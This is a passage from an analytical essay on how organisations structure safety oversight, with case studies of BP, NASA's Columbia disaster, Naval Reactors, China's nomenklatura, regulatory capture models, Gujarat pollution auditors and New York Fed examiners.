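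BP had already reorganised its safety oversight after an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005. In Claims Journal's *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit* (2010), a BP spokesman said that Bly would be stronger than earlier safety chiefs because he would have representatives in each business unit who could intervene. This arrangement avoids the main drawback of the Red Army's system, since work goes ahead without S&OR's approval unless somebody objects. But embedded experts who like their colleagues will find reasons not to object, and S&OR achieves little if its staff rarely object.

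BP's history shows how easily a company can undo such an arrangement. One question in ProPublica's *The Questions BP Didn't Answer* (2010) was about BP's Alaska subsidiary, which had moved its health, safety and environment oversight team to a lower tier of management and cut the team's direct line to the subsidiary's president. This happened soon after Tony Hayward, Dudley's predecessor, became BP's chief executive. The change weakened the team without anyone having to overrule it on a particular danger. A chief executive also gave S&OR its line to the top, and a later one could remove it.

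When BP announced S&OR, it also announced a review of how it rewarded performance. Critics had said the company's incentives encouraged managers to put profits and cost-cutting ahead of safety. The review may have been as important as the embedded staff, because bonuses influence what hundreds of people do all day, whereas an overseer can object to only a few things a week.

### NASA after Columbia

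The space shuttle programme already had safety staff in the relevant meetings when it lost Columbia. In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but programme managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without evidence that might have proved it. Safety staff worked alongside these engineers, in the mission evaluation room and on the mission management team, but remained largely silent. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

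Their silence had much to do with how NASA had set up their jobs. The shuttle programme paid for its own safety oversight, so the amount of oversight depended on the programme's budget. The safety staff could not do detailed analyses of their own, so the people they argued with almost always knew more. One safety official at the Johnson Space Center advised the programme and also represented headquarters when it reviewed the programme's safety, so he was reviewing his own work.

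The programme also decided what counted as a problem. When foam hit a booster on a flight in October 2002, the first recommendation was to class it as an in-flight anomaly. The programme instead made it an "action", due only after the next launch. Such mislabelling weakens mandatory review, and in this case it had fatal consequences. The programme could also excuse itself from its own requirements. Of the 4,222 hazards on its list that could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, 3,233 (77 per cent) had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

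The investigators wanted NASA to take these decisions away from the programme. Warwick, reporting on their findings for the aviation news service FlightGlobal, quoted one of them: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." They recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements, have sole power to grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under such a system, a manager who wants to depart from a requirement has to persuade someone outside the programme, instead of engineers having to persuade managers, as they had to before Columbia's return.

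The investigators' main evidence came from comparisons. The United States Air Force used an outside corporation, free of schedule and cost pressure, to check each launch from design to countdown. Its launches failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The gap is large, but military and commercial launches may differ in other ways, such as how much the customer will pay for reliability, so independent checks probably don't explain all of it.

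In its plan for returning to flight, NASA (2004) pointed to its new Engineering and Safety Center, which provides independent testing, analysis and review. Such a centre can supply knowledge that the safety staff lack. But programme managers can proceed despite an independent review unless someone else has to approve the waiver.

### Hopkins's case for central reporting lines

Drawing on examples like these, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that an organisation's structure shapes its culture, so educational campaigns to win employees' hearts and minds seldom work. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019) called this a radical departure from his earlier books.

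In a decentralised company, the safety specialist in a unit answers to a manager whom the company judges mainly by profit and production. If the two disagree, the manager wins, and everyone watching learns what the company really values. A specialist who answers to a central function can appeal to someone who outranks the manager. Hopkins drew on cases from the petroleum and mining industries and the Australian Air Force. In an interview with the trade magazine Safety Solutions, he called for a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and has the power to impose rules. He suggested that talk of safety culture is popular partly because it doesn't require companies to change their structure.

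Boeing's chief executive set up a working group in 2025 to write new values for the company, after two of the company's 737 Max aircraft had crashed and part of the fuselage had blown off another. Hopkins (2025) took this as a new example in *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change*, arguing that quality staff should answer to an executive in charge of quality control rather than to local business managers. He cited the anthropologist Geert Hofstede, who thought that leaders can do little to change adults' values in a planned way but can change shared practices by changing structures and systems. *Culture follows structure*, from HSSIB, the body that investigates safety in England's health service, applies similar reasoning to hospitals and treats staff's silence as evidence about the system rather than about their characters.

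NASA's experience gives some support to Hopkins. Its officials told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first glimmer of a problem. The principle was sound, but it did not help the engineers who tried and failed to get a photograph of the shuttle in orbit.

Hopkins's evidence is weaker on how much structure matters by itself. Case studies can show how a manager's targets overrode a specialist's warning, but not how often companies with the same structure avoid trouble. Leaders who care about safety are also more likely to set up a central function, and they would probably run a safer company even without one. The Red Army complicates his argument too, because its commissars reported to the party, outside the military chain of command, and many still became passive observers. A central reporting line can carry a warning out of the unit only if someone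 is willing to give it.

### Whether safety becomes somebody else's job

One objection to a separate safety line is that managers will leave safety to it. If the overseer has seen a plan and said nothing, a busy manager may stop worrying about it. Suppose a unit catches 80 per cent of its own serious faults and an overseer catches half of the rest, so that together they catch 90 per cent. If the unit relaxes because the overseer is there and catches only 60 per cent, the total falls back to 80 per cent, the same as without an overseer.

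The usual reply is to keep the managers responsible. According to BP's 2010 annual report, as reported by PropertyCasualty360 (2011), the business line remained accountable for operations, while S&OR provided independent checks and had authority to intervene. Under this arrangement, a refinery manager cannot excuse an explosion by pointing out that S&OR had not objected. Hopkins wants something similar at Boeing, where the immediate supervisor would have to answer every safety report, even though the central safety body also received it.

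The United States Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which the Columbia investigators admired, divides the work differently. Its technical authority sets the requirements for reactors and is responsible for their safety, while other people manage cost and schedule. This weakens the objection considerably, because the engineers who design a reactor cannot leave its safety to a separate group of inspectors. However, an organisation that copies this arrangement must put many of its best engineers outside the control of those who run its projects, so the oversight body is no longer small.

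BP's reply works better when the overseer has the authority to stop work than when her signature is required. A signature is evidence that she agreed, and a manager in trouble will point to it. The Red Army's statutes of 1937 and 1941 made this worse by holding commander and commissar equally responsible for the unit, so that each could blame the other. The decree of October 1942 returned full responsibility to the commander. An overseer should probably answer only for whether she looked, reported honestly and objected when she had reason to.

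### When staff have a reason to talk

Suppose an engineer has made a mistake that the overseer may or may not discover. Let A be his loss if he admits it, C his loss if she finds out that he hid it, and q the chance that she does. He does better to admit it if A is less than q × C. If the company punishes the mistake equally either way, A equals C, and he never gains by admitting it because q is less than 1, even if she would find nine mistakes out of ten. As with random checks, the penalty for hiding has to grow as the chance of discovery falls.

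Placing an overseer inside a unit raises the chance of detecting a hidden problem (q), but the company sets the penalties for admitting a problem (A) and for being caught hiding one (C). In the Red Army of 1937, admitting a problem could lead to arrest, and the punishment for hiding one could not be much worse. People in that position hide problems more carefully from a resident overseer than from a visiting one, because the resident is more likely to notice them.

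Hopkins's proposal for Boeing would bring A down to zero or below. Employees would report any concern in writing, and the report would go automatically to their supervisor, a more senior manager and a central safety body whose head reports to the chief executive. The company would guarantee not to penalise the employee who made the report or anyone it was about. About every three months, each site would pick the most helpful report and pay its author a thousand dollars or more. Hopkins opposes targets for the number of reports because they would produce more than the system could handle.

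The guarantee conflicts with deterrence. In Java and Brazil, audits reduced theft because officials feared the consequences, and a company that never penalises anyone named in a report removes some of that fear. It could instead protect staff who report honest mistakes before the overseer finds them, and punish concealment and deliberate wrongdoing. But the engineer then has to guess whether the company will regard his mistake as honest, and the more he doubts it, the higher A becomes.

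Staff also need to benefit from talking to overseers. An engineer gains little by explaining a worrying test result to someone who cannot understand it, as the shuttle's safety staff often could not. There is more reason to tell an overseer who understands the problem and can get the engineer two more weeks of testing. Hopkins recommends that the head of the central safety body ask the chief executive for money to fix serious problems, even if the fixes cost millions of dollars.

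The resident overseer's power to stop work raises A even if nobody is ever punished, because the engineer's colleagues will blame him for a month's delay. One remedy is to limit her to listening, advising and reporting, and let the central body decide whether to stop anything. This may work for a while, but staff will become guarded again if they notice that stop orders tend to follow their conversations with her.

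## Controlling who gets appointed and promoted

Premise 3 is that power over careers makes staff comply. An overseer with 24 minutes a week for each member of staff will miss most of what they do, but this may not matter if staff want her good opinion or already agree with her. Appointment power can achieve both, because staff who expect the oversight body to judge them try to anticipate its wishes, and the body can fill posts with people who share its aims.

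Suppose promotion is worth a year's pay to an engineer in the invented company, and the overseers' good opinion raises his chance of promotion from 20 to 30 per cent. Their good opinion is then worth a tenth of a year's pay to him, about four times as much as avoiding the 5 per cent risk of dismissal in the earlier example of random checks. He doesn't know which piece of work will shape their opinion, so he has a reason to be careful with all of it. But he gains little from being careful unless their opinion depends on how he works, so the overseers still have to observe something. They can, however, judge a record built up over years instead of catching each decision as he makes it.

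Appointing people who share the oversight body's aims works even if nobody is trying to please the overseers. If half of the candidates for team leader share those aims, and the overseers judge a candidate correctly 70 per cent of the time, then 70 per cent of those they approve will share the aims. If they later choose unit heads from among these team leaders and judge them equally well, the share rises to 84 per cent. These figures are optimistic, because someone who fooled the overseers once will probably fool them again, and ambitious people soon learn which opinions to express.

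Controlling appointments also takes little work. If the company has 300 management posts and people stay in each for five years, 60 fall vacant every year. Spending 30 hours on each vacancy would take 1,800 hours, which is a year's work for one of the fifty overseers, or 2 per cent of their combined time.

### Choosing, vetoing, promoting and removing

Choosing someone for a post requires the most knowledge, because the overseers have to understand the job and know who could do it, including people they have never worked with.

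Overseers can veto a candidate knowing only about that candidate, which makes a veto the easiest power for a small body to use. It can keep out a dangerous appointee, but it does little to steer the company, because managers still choose whom to propose. Suppose a manager ranks five candidates, and the overseers find two of them unacceptable, including his favourite. They veto the favourite, and he appoints his second choice, who may be the one they like least of the three they can accept. They could pretend that this candidate is unacceptable too and use another veto, but the post would stay empty for longer and the unit would blame them for it.

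To decide promotions, overseers have to compare what people have done, which is difficult when several people claim credit for the same project. Control over promotions also gives overseers no influence over people who have risen as far as they can or want to. To remove someone, overseers need evidence about that person's conduct that is strong enough to overcome the job protections Weber described. Removal is also of limited use if managers choose the successor, since they can pick someone who will do the same thing more discreetly.

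### The nomenklatura

Ruling communist parties controlled appointments across whole countries. Under the nomenklatura system, party committees at each level kept lists of leading posts that nobody could fill without their approval. Burns (1987), in *China's Nomenklatura System*, called it arguably the party's major instrument of control over China's political, economic, social and cultural institutions. In China, the Central Committee's Organization Department managed most of the list of the country's most senior posts and shared the rest with two other departments. In the Soviet Union, 17 Central Committee departments divided the work.

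The party rarely had to make an appointment in its own name. If a bureau of the People's Bank of China needed a new deputy head, the head of the bureau proposed one to the bank's party core group, a handful of party members inside the bank. If the group agreed, the bank made the appointment. Elections worked similarly, since a party committee approved the nominees before anyone voted. Formally the party had only a veto, but its committees also kept reserve lists of people suitable for future vacancies, so a manager who proposed someone from a list was choosing among people the party had already selected.

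Burns reports estimates that the Soviet Central Committee's list had 51,000 posts and that all Soviet lists together had about 2 million, or 1.5 to 2 per cent of the labour force. For China, he estimated about 5,000 posts on the central list after 1984 and about 8 million in all, roughly 1.5 per cent of the labour force. The Chinese total is rough because it comes from a census count of people in positions of responsibility.

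China's central list had been much longer. Until 1984, the Central Committee approved appointments two levels down, in the provinces and in the prefectures below them. In 1983 it directly managed 13,000 officials. If each stayed in a post for five years, it would have to approve 2,600 appointments a year, or ten every working day. Burns writes that review was sometimes a formality because there were too many cases to examine in detail. The Central Committee was also out of touch with local needs and sometimes wrongly overruled local recommendations.

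Provincial committees often sent in incomplete reports on the changes they proposed, and sometimes announced an appointment before seeking approval. The Central Committee complained in 1982 that by then it was "not convenient to make a change". The provincial committees ignored the centre's rules even though their members' own posts were on the central list, which gave the centre power over their careers. This is fairly direct evidence against a simple version of premise 3, since officials will not anticipate the wishes of a body that is too busy to notice what they do.

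In August 1984 the Central Committee gave up control of about two thirds of the posts on its list and limited party committees to approving appointments one level down. It wanted to make the list manageable, encourage local initiative and give enterprises more autonomy. It kept some oversight of tens of thousands of posts just below the main list by putting them on a second one. Lower bodies could fill these posts themselves, but they had to report each appointment and send in further reports every six months.

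The centre may have lost very little by giving up control of lower-level appointments. Suppose that leaders who share the centre's aims appoint someone who also shares them nine times out of ten, and that other leaders never do. If the centre chooses the provincial leaders and they choose the prefectural leaders, 81 per cent of the prefectural leaders will share its aims. The centre would do better by choosing them itself only if it got more than 81 per cent of the choices right, which is doubtful for thousands of people it knew mainly from their files.

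A large party hierarchy ran this system, with as many levels as the state's own. The party had committees for 30 provinces and other units of that rank, 175 prefectures and more than 2,000 counties, and bureaus for appointments worked under the provincial and local committees. The 1982 census counted about 1.3 million people in positions of responsibility in the party and in mass organisations such as trade unions, compared with 0.9 million in state organs. Most of these 1.3 million did not handle appointments, so the personnel apparatus was much smaller than this figure. But the party reached millions of posts through this hierarchy, which is very different from the few hundred inspectors Lenin had in mind.

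The party and the state also overlapped. A ministry's party core group usually had three to five members, and its secretary was usually the minister or a deputy minister. So the person who ran the ministry often led the group that approved its appointments for the party.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, a much smaller organisation that directs the United States Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, offers better evidence for premise 3. According to the Naval Submarine League, it grew out of a group of five officers and three civilians who studied reactors at Oak Ridge shortly after the Second World War. Hyman Rickover, then a captain, led the group. By 1979 he was an admiral, responsible for 153 reactors, most of them aboard the Navy's 127 nuclear-powered ships.

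Two months after the Three Mile Island accident, Rickover told a congressional subcommittee how he ran the naval reactor programme (*Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, 1979). He said that no naval reactor had had an accident in the 26 years since the first one began operating. This was his own account, but the record is still impressive, covering more than 1,800 reactor-years (the operating years of all the reactors added together). Even so, if accidents happened on average once every 600 reactor-years, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none over that period.

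Rickover controlled who could operate a reactor, though others narrowed the field before he met the candidates. According to Naval History (1992), officers who wanted to serve on ships normally had to be in the top half of their class, and those who wanted to join his headquarters had to be in the top tenth. Krahn, a former engineer in the programme, writes in *Naval Reactors (NR)* that three senior members of staff then interviewed each candidate, with no fixed questions or criteria, before Rickover interviewed the candidate himself and made the decision. The interviewers cared most about intelligence, forcefulness and common sense.

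From 1951 to 1979 the programme trained about 7,000 officers, or roughly five a week, and Rickover would have interviewed many more whom he rejected. Senior naval officers kept asking him to abolish the interviews and admit everyone who met an academic standard. He refused, saying some people could pass the course and still be unfit to take charge of a reactor at sea. He may have been right, but the safety record can't show how many good officers he turned away.

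Rickover also had strong powers of removal. He approved every dismissal of an officer from the programme's school, and anyone who used illegal drugs after joining the Navy lost their place for good. But the Navy controlled promotion, which worked against the oversight body he ran inside it. The Navy expected its engineering officers to move on after three or four years, which Rickover thought was too short to master a nuclear job. He kept winning extensions for his staff, but Krahn writes that these ruined their chances of promotion. Some resigned and stayed on as civilians, while others left.

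Rickover could also find out how his choices had turned out. Naval Reactors had its own representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and contractors that worked for it, and the Department of Energy's *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026) still has a separate section on these field representatives. His field and headquarters staff inspected crews, and he reviewed the results. The captain of every nuclear ship had to write to him periodically about problems with the propulsion plant. Most of this information reached him without passing through the rest of the Navy, where each layer of command might have softened it.

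It is harder to say how much of the safety record came from selection. Krahn thought selection was probably more important than training or qualification, because training cannot make an unsuitable person suitable. However, he was recommending the programme's personnel practices to the Department of Energy, and did not weigh them against the programme's technical authority, which extended to approving contractors' detailed specifications. Naval Reactors expected its engineers to be as good as the contractors' best.

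For example, people often urged Rickover to reduce the radiation shielding on new ships. Removing 100 tons of it would have made a typical submarine only 2 per cent lighter, but would have raised the crew's exposure to ten times the current level. He refused. Even well-chosen officers could not have undone the effects of thinner shielding.

A stable technology made it easier to select people. Rickover's group had looked at three kinds of reactor and dropped the gas-cooled one for naval use in 1949. The programme came to rely on ordinary water as a coolant because engineers already understood it well, and it applied what it learned from one plant to all the others. This gave it decades to learn what kind of person runs such a plant well. Long tenure also helped, since Rickover had been in charge for more than thirty years and about a quarter of his headquarters engineers had been in the programme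 for more than twenty. A company whose products change completely every two years cannot learn from its appointments in the same way.

Rickover thought it was a mistake to single out one factor as the key. He told the subcommittee about an admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept having engineering problems. The admiral asked for a copy of one of Rickover's procedures, but it did not help. Rickover had an interest in defending all of his powers, but the story is plausible. Selection probably mattered most at sea, where nobody from headquarters could watch the crew for months at a time. Conservative design limited the damage when a well-chosen crew made mistakes, and Rickover learned from inspections when he had chosen badly. Naval Reactors therefore supports premise 3 when control over appointments is combined with these other powers. It is much weaker evidence about a body that controls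 appointments but has no say over the technology.

### Loyalty at the expense of competence

Rickover wanted forceful and intelligent people, but someone who worries about betrayal may prefer less capable ones. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler whose chief minister, or vizier, might join a plot against him. A competent vizier is better at telling which plotters are likely to succeed, which makes him more dangerous to the ruler. Weak rulers therefore tend to hire mediocre but loyal people.

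For example, suppose one plot in four would succeed with the vizier's help, and he gains 2 from joining a successful plot and loses 3 from joining a failed one. A vizier who cannot tell the plots apart would lose 1.75 on average by joining one, so he stays loyal. A vizier who can tell them apart joins only the plots that will succeed. The ruler is therefore safer with the incompetent vizier, even though the country may be worse run.

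In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the model's two authors called it a "toy model", good for illustration but not for precise forecasts. Still, a unit head who wants to hide a risky project from his overseer is in a position like the vizier's. A clever one knows which projects she would miss and hides only those. Overseers who mainly fear being fooled may therefore prefer unit heads who aren't clever enough to do it, and the company's engineering will suffer.

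Egorov and Sonin also point out that a dictator can punish a traitor only after surviving the plot. Overseers have a milder version of this problem. A unit head who expects the chief executive to disband the oversight body next year has little reason to care what its members think of his promotion, so premise 3 depends partly on premise 6.

In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) considers what subordinates could get elsewhere. In a company, the best engineers usually have the most other offers, so an oversight body that rewards people for depending on its goodwill will mostly reward those whom nobody else wants to hire.

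Naval Reactors seems to have largely escaped this trade-off. Its officers could hardly overthrow Rickover, and examinations, drills and inspections quickly exposed poor work, so he could choose people for their ability. The trade-off should be worse where performance is hard to measure and the overseers' position is insecure.

### Telling the overseer what she already thinks

Power over careers can also corrupt the information that overseers need. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* why staff have an incentive to agree with a supervisor who judges them subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model. A boss wants to know some quantity, such as the best value for part of a design. An employee can work hard to estimate it accurately, and the boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true value, she can reward him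 only by how close his estimate is to hers.

His best report is then his best guess at what the overseer thinks. If he knows nothing about her view, that guess is his own finding, because both of them are estimating the same thing. But if he knows something about her view, he gains by moving his report towards it. Suppose an engineer's tests suggest that a product has a 10 per cent chance of failing badly, and he has heard that the overseer thinks it is 2 per cent. He might report 6 per cent, halfway between the two. She may then treat his report as independent evidence and settle on 4 per cent, even though the tests pointed to 10.

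Prendergast found that firms may do better without incentive pay of this kind, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, found that competition for promotion can also reduce honesty when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives later to test it. Both conditions are likely to hold for rare disasters. Overseers tend to have strong views about danger, and a unit can do something unsafe for ten years without an accident, so nobody finds out whose estimate was better.

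If the overseer is known to be a pessimist, engineers who want her support will instead exaggerate risks, and she will gradually lose the ability to tell a serious warning from one meant to please her. She can reduce the problem by keeping her opinion to herself until she has read the report, though this is hard for someone who attends the unit's meetings every day. She can also judge people on predictions that somebody can check within a few months, such as how many faults the next round of tests will find.

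### What patronage did to colonial governors

Overseers who control careers may favour people they know. Britain's Colonial Office allowed this for decades and kept detailed records. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) combined personnel and public finance data on colonial governors from 1854 to 1966 to study how connections to their superior affected their careers and work.

Xu (2017), the working-paper version, compared the same governor at times when he had a connection to his superior, the minister in London, and times when he did not. When the minister changed, a governor might gain or lose a connection even though nothing about him had changed. Simply comparing well-connected governors with others would be misleading, because the two groups may have differed in ability or upbringing.

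While patronage lasted, governors were more likely to be promoted to a better-paid colony when they were connected to their superior. While connected, they also granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. Both the promotion gap and the performance gap disappeared after patronage appointments were abolished. Other things changed over those 112 years, so this before-and-after comparison is less convincing than comparing the same governor with and without a connection. But if connected governors had simply been worse at the job, it is unclear why ending patronage would have closed the performance gap.

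These governors had less reason to anticipate anyone's wishes. The engineer in the first example was motivated to work carefully because doing so could earn him the overseers' good opinion, whereas a governor whose friend would promote him anyway could relax. The damage may also have lasted, since Xu (2019), in *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity*, found that countries that had more patronage governors are less able to raise taxes today.

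In a post for the World Bank, Xu weighed the appointment of loyal subordinates against the risk that whoever holds the power will favour friends. The same method of choosing people can lead to both. China's Communist Party encouraged officials to recommend people they knew personally for its reserve lists, because it feared that relying on paper qualifications would let in "tricksters and charlatans". This probably kept out some charlatans, but it also gave every official a way to help his friends.

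An overseer embedded in a unit will have friends there after a few years, so overseers from elsewhere should probably decide the unit's promotions, even though they know less about the candidates. Replacing judgement with fixed rules would be safer still, but it would remove much of overseers' discretion to reward conduct that the rules don't cover.

### How a veto changes who gets the job

The powers of a post also influence who gets it. In an online discussion of OpenAI's safety rules, someone suggested giving two of the company's senior safety officials a veto over developing and releasing models. Another participant replied that this might help less than it seemed, because the company would choose different people for posts that carried a veto. An official who notices problems but has to persuade others to act might be more useful than one who has a veto but doesn't notice problems.

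Suppose an official without a veto notices 60 per cent of serious dangers and persuades managers to act on half of them, so that she prevents 30 per cent. If the company gave her a veto, she could prevent all 60 per cent. But managers who fear the veto may fill the post with someone they are more comfortable with, who notices only 20 per cent. Even if he vetoes all of those, he prevents fewer than she did by persuasion. The veto is an improvement only if its holder notices more than 30 per cent of serious dangers.

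The objection is weaker if a good official already holds the post, because the company gets the full benefit until she leaves. It is also weaker if the people she can veto do not choose her successor. Anthropic, another AI developer, has applied this idea to its board by letting outside trustees appoint directors. China's Central Committee seems to have seen the same danger in 1984. While handing control of most of its appointments to lower bodies, it added to its own list of appointments the heads of the groups that inspected the central ministries for corruption.

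## How overseers come to side with those they oversee

An overseer can join a unit intending to do the job properly and, a few years later, be arguing the unit's case to the board. Capture means that overseers serve the interests of those they oversee. Premise 4, that overseers stay loyal to their purpose, assumes that capture is rare. A captured overseer may do more harm than an empty post, because her approval reassures a board that might otherwise ask questions.

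The crudest way to capture an overseer is through favours, from bribes to invitations to the right dinners. The hope of a later job can also sway her, even if nobody offers one, because she can work out for herself whom not to offend. (The same hope can make her more diligent if employers like to hire people who find what others missed.) She also depends on the unit she oversees for information. If its engineers stop explaining things to her, she can't do her job, so she has a reason to let small matters go. Finally, daily contact can change what she believes, until a danger no longer worries her. She then expects nothing in return for her leniency, and would defend her reports under oath because she believes them.

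### Capture, agreement and fear

If an overseer approves 95 of a unit's 100 plans, the approval rate doesn't show whether she has been captured. The plans may be good, or she may doubt many of them but be too frightened to say so.

Suppose an overseer approves 95 of a unit's 100 plans. To check her judgment, the body can have a visiting overseer with no ties to the unit review the same plans. If he also approves about 95, she was probably right, unless the whole profession shares a blind spot. If he approves only 80, someone should talk to her in confidence. If she then lists 15 plans that had worried her, she needs protection from whoever frightened her. If she still thinks all 95 were fine, protection won't help, and the body may have to move her.

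Real cases are often harder to classify. In August 2019, people from the nuclear industry met privately with managers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power in the United States. They asked the managers to halt a series of experiments on a type of fire hazard, purportedly because the test procedures were inadequate. One manager ordered a halt the same day. The NRC later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures, so the halt wasted about $377,000. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) concluded that undocumented contacts with the industry had influenced the decision. That is compatible with capture, but also with a manager who honestly found the argument convincing. Advance notice and a written summary, which NRC policy required for meetings about pending decisions, would have made it easier to tell which it was.

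### What it costs to keep an overseer honest

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analysed a hierarchy with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. Only the agent produces anything. The principal cannot see how hard the agent works, but the supervisor sees some evidence of it and reports to the principal. In one example, a production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. The engineer can forge evidence to make the number look smaller.

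If the principal can observe every payment between the engineer and the worker, she only has to pay the engineer a fixed salary. He then gains nothing by lying, and she can reward the worker according to the engineer's report, as if she had inspected the pieces herself.

Secret payments ruin this arrangement. The worker earns less when the engineer reports more faulty pieces, so he is willing to bribe the engineer to leave some out. The fixed salary gives the engineer no reason to refuse. Docking the engineer's pay when he reports faulty pieces makes things worse, because both men then lose money if he tells the truth. In this example, the principal can learn nothing from the engineer however much she pays him, so she would do better not to hire one.

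Tirole called this an extreme case. The principal can recover some information by tying the engineer's pay to something she observes later that is related to quality, such as how many customers return the product. This works reasonably well for faulty pieces but badly for rare disasters, where there may be nothing to observe for years. Tirole noted that the problem disappears if the supervisor is willing to bear all the financial risk, but no overseer could pay for the damage that a large organisation can do.

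Favours usually lose some of their value before they reach the overseer, so the principal can keep her honest with a smaller reward than in Tirole's example. Let G be what the overseer's silence is worth to the unit, and k the share of G that can reach her as favours. The overseer does at least as well by reporting honestly if the reward for doing so is at least kG. With G = 100 and k = 0.3, the reward must be at least 30.

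The oversight body can reduce this sum by making silence risky. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone later discovers her silence, and she would then lose 200, her expected loss is 20, so a reward of 10 is enough. The body can also reduce G, for example by treating units leniently when a problem comes to light early.

But G is largest for the problems that matter most. If silence about a flaw in a major product were worth 10,000, the same overseer would need a reward of 3,000, and a bonus designed for everyday problems would be too small to make her report the flaw. An overseer who earns 30 for each problem also has a reason to invent some, or to threaten the unit with a report that she doesn't intend to write. So she should receive the reward only after someone else has confirmed the problem.

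### Why career favours are harder to block than cash

A cash bribe is illegal and leaves traces, and the overseer has to explain where the money came from, which keeps k low. Tirole expected most hidden rewards to take other forms, and there are many ways to reward an overseer through her career. A unit head can praise her to a vice-president, or recommend her two years later for a post she wants. Nobody can tell these favours from honest praise, and the two need never discuss them.

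Career favours may also cost the unit almost nothing. A unit with a vacancy has to hire somebody, so a job worth 50 to the overseer can be practically free for the manager who gives it to her, and k can then rise above 0.3. An organisation can block the most obvious favour by forbidding overseers to take jobs in the units they have checked. But it can't forbid every kind word, and a strict ban will put off some of the best recruits, who know the work and may want to return to it.

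Tirole cited the French sociologist Michel Crozier as evidence that supervisors side with those below them. Crozier had studied an accounting agency in Paris and the state tobacco monopoly. He found that it was very hard to get information from foremen about their own shops, because they mostly took the employees' side. Technical engineers similarly protected the privileges of their maintenance workers. Two French bureaucracies are a small sample, but the behaviour is easy to understand, since a foreman needs his workers' goodwill every day and head office's only occasionally.

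An overseer can also do a unit a favour without lying. If she doesn't look for problems, her reports contain no false statement for anyone to catch. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to supervisors whom the agent pays to stop looking. They found that the principal can ignore this danger if looking is likely to produce information with little effort. It presumably matters more when an overseer would need weeks of work to find anything, because everyone will believe her when she says she found nothing.

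### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an overseer comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to commission pollution audits from private firms. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment to test what would happen if plants lost this control.

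The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept hiring auditors as before. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom they paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

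Plants in the treatment group also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Duflo and colleagues had not changed the limits or the fines, so the plants were apparently reacting to the prospect that the regulator would see their true emissions.

Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, which is hard to explain by their character. In terms of the earlier calculation, central payment and random assignment reduced k, because a plant could no longer reward an auditor with next year's contract. Repeat measurements made a false report riskier.

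The experiment changed all these things together, so it can't show how well central payment would have worked without the repeat measurements. The auditors only visited the plants, so the results concern money and provide little evidence about the effects of daily contact. A technician can check an emissions reading by measuring the chimney again, but a judgement that a design is safe is harder to check because two honest engineers may disagree about it.

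An internal oversight body cannot copy the scheme exactly, because the same company ultimately pays both the overseers and the units. It can come close if the board sets its budget and the body itself decides which overseers are assigned to which units. It can also repeat a sample of each overseer's checks and plant violations to see whether she reports them.

### Bank examiners in New York

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks and stations examiners inside them. A bank cannot promote or dismiss these examiners, so they should be harder to capture than overseers on a company's payroll.

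In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked the finance professor David Beim to study systemic risk, Beim (2014) told the Senate. Beim's report described a culture too risk-averse to respond quickly to new challenges. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) quotes the report's finding that a number of people thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks, and had therefore been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked him to take the quote out of the report, but he left it in. He said that they were embarrassed and gave no argument.

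Three weeks is very little time to earn a job offer or get used to a risk. If the supervisor was right, new examiners were probably learning deference from their colleagues at the New York Fed as well as from the bank. This rests on one person's remark in a footnote, though Beim's broader finding suggests the same.

The New York Fed then hired a wave of expert examiners, among them Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance. It placed her at the investment bank Goldman Sachs in November 2011 and dismissed her after seven months. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio, according to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*. She sued, claiming her superiors had retaliated because she would not back down from a negative finding about Goldman. A judge threw out the case without ruling on the merits because, according to ProPublica, the facts did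 not fit the statute she had sued under. The New York Fed said in a statement quoted by PBS that it had dismissed her purely for poor performance.

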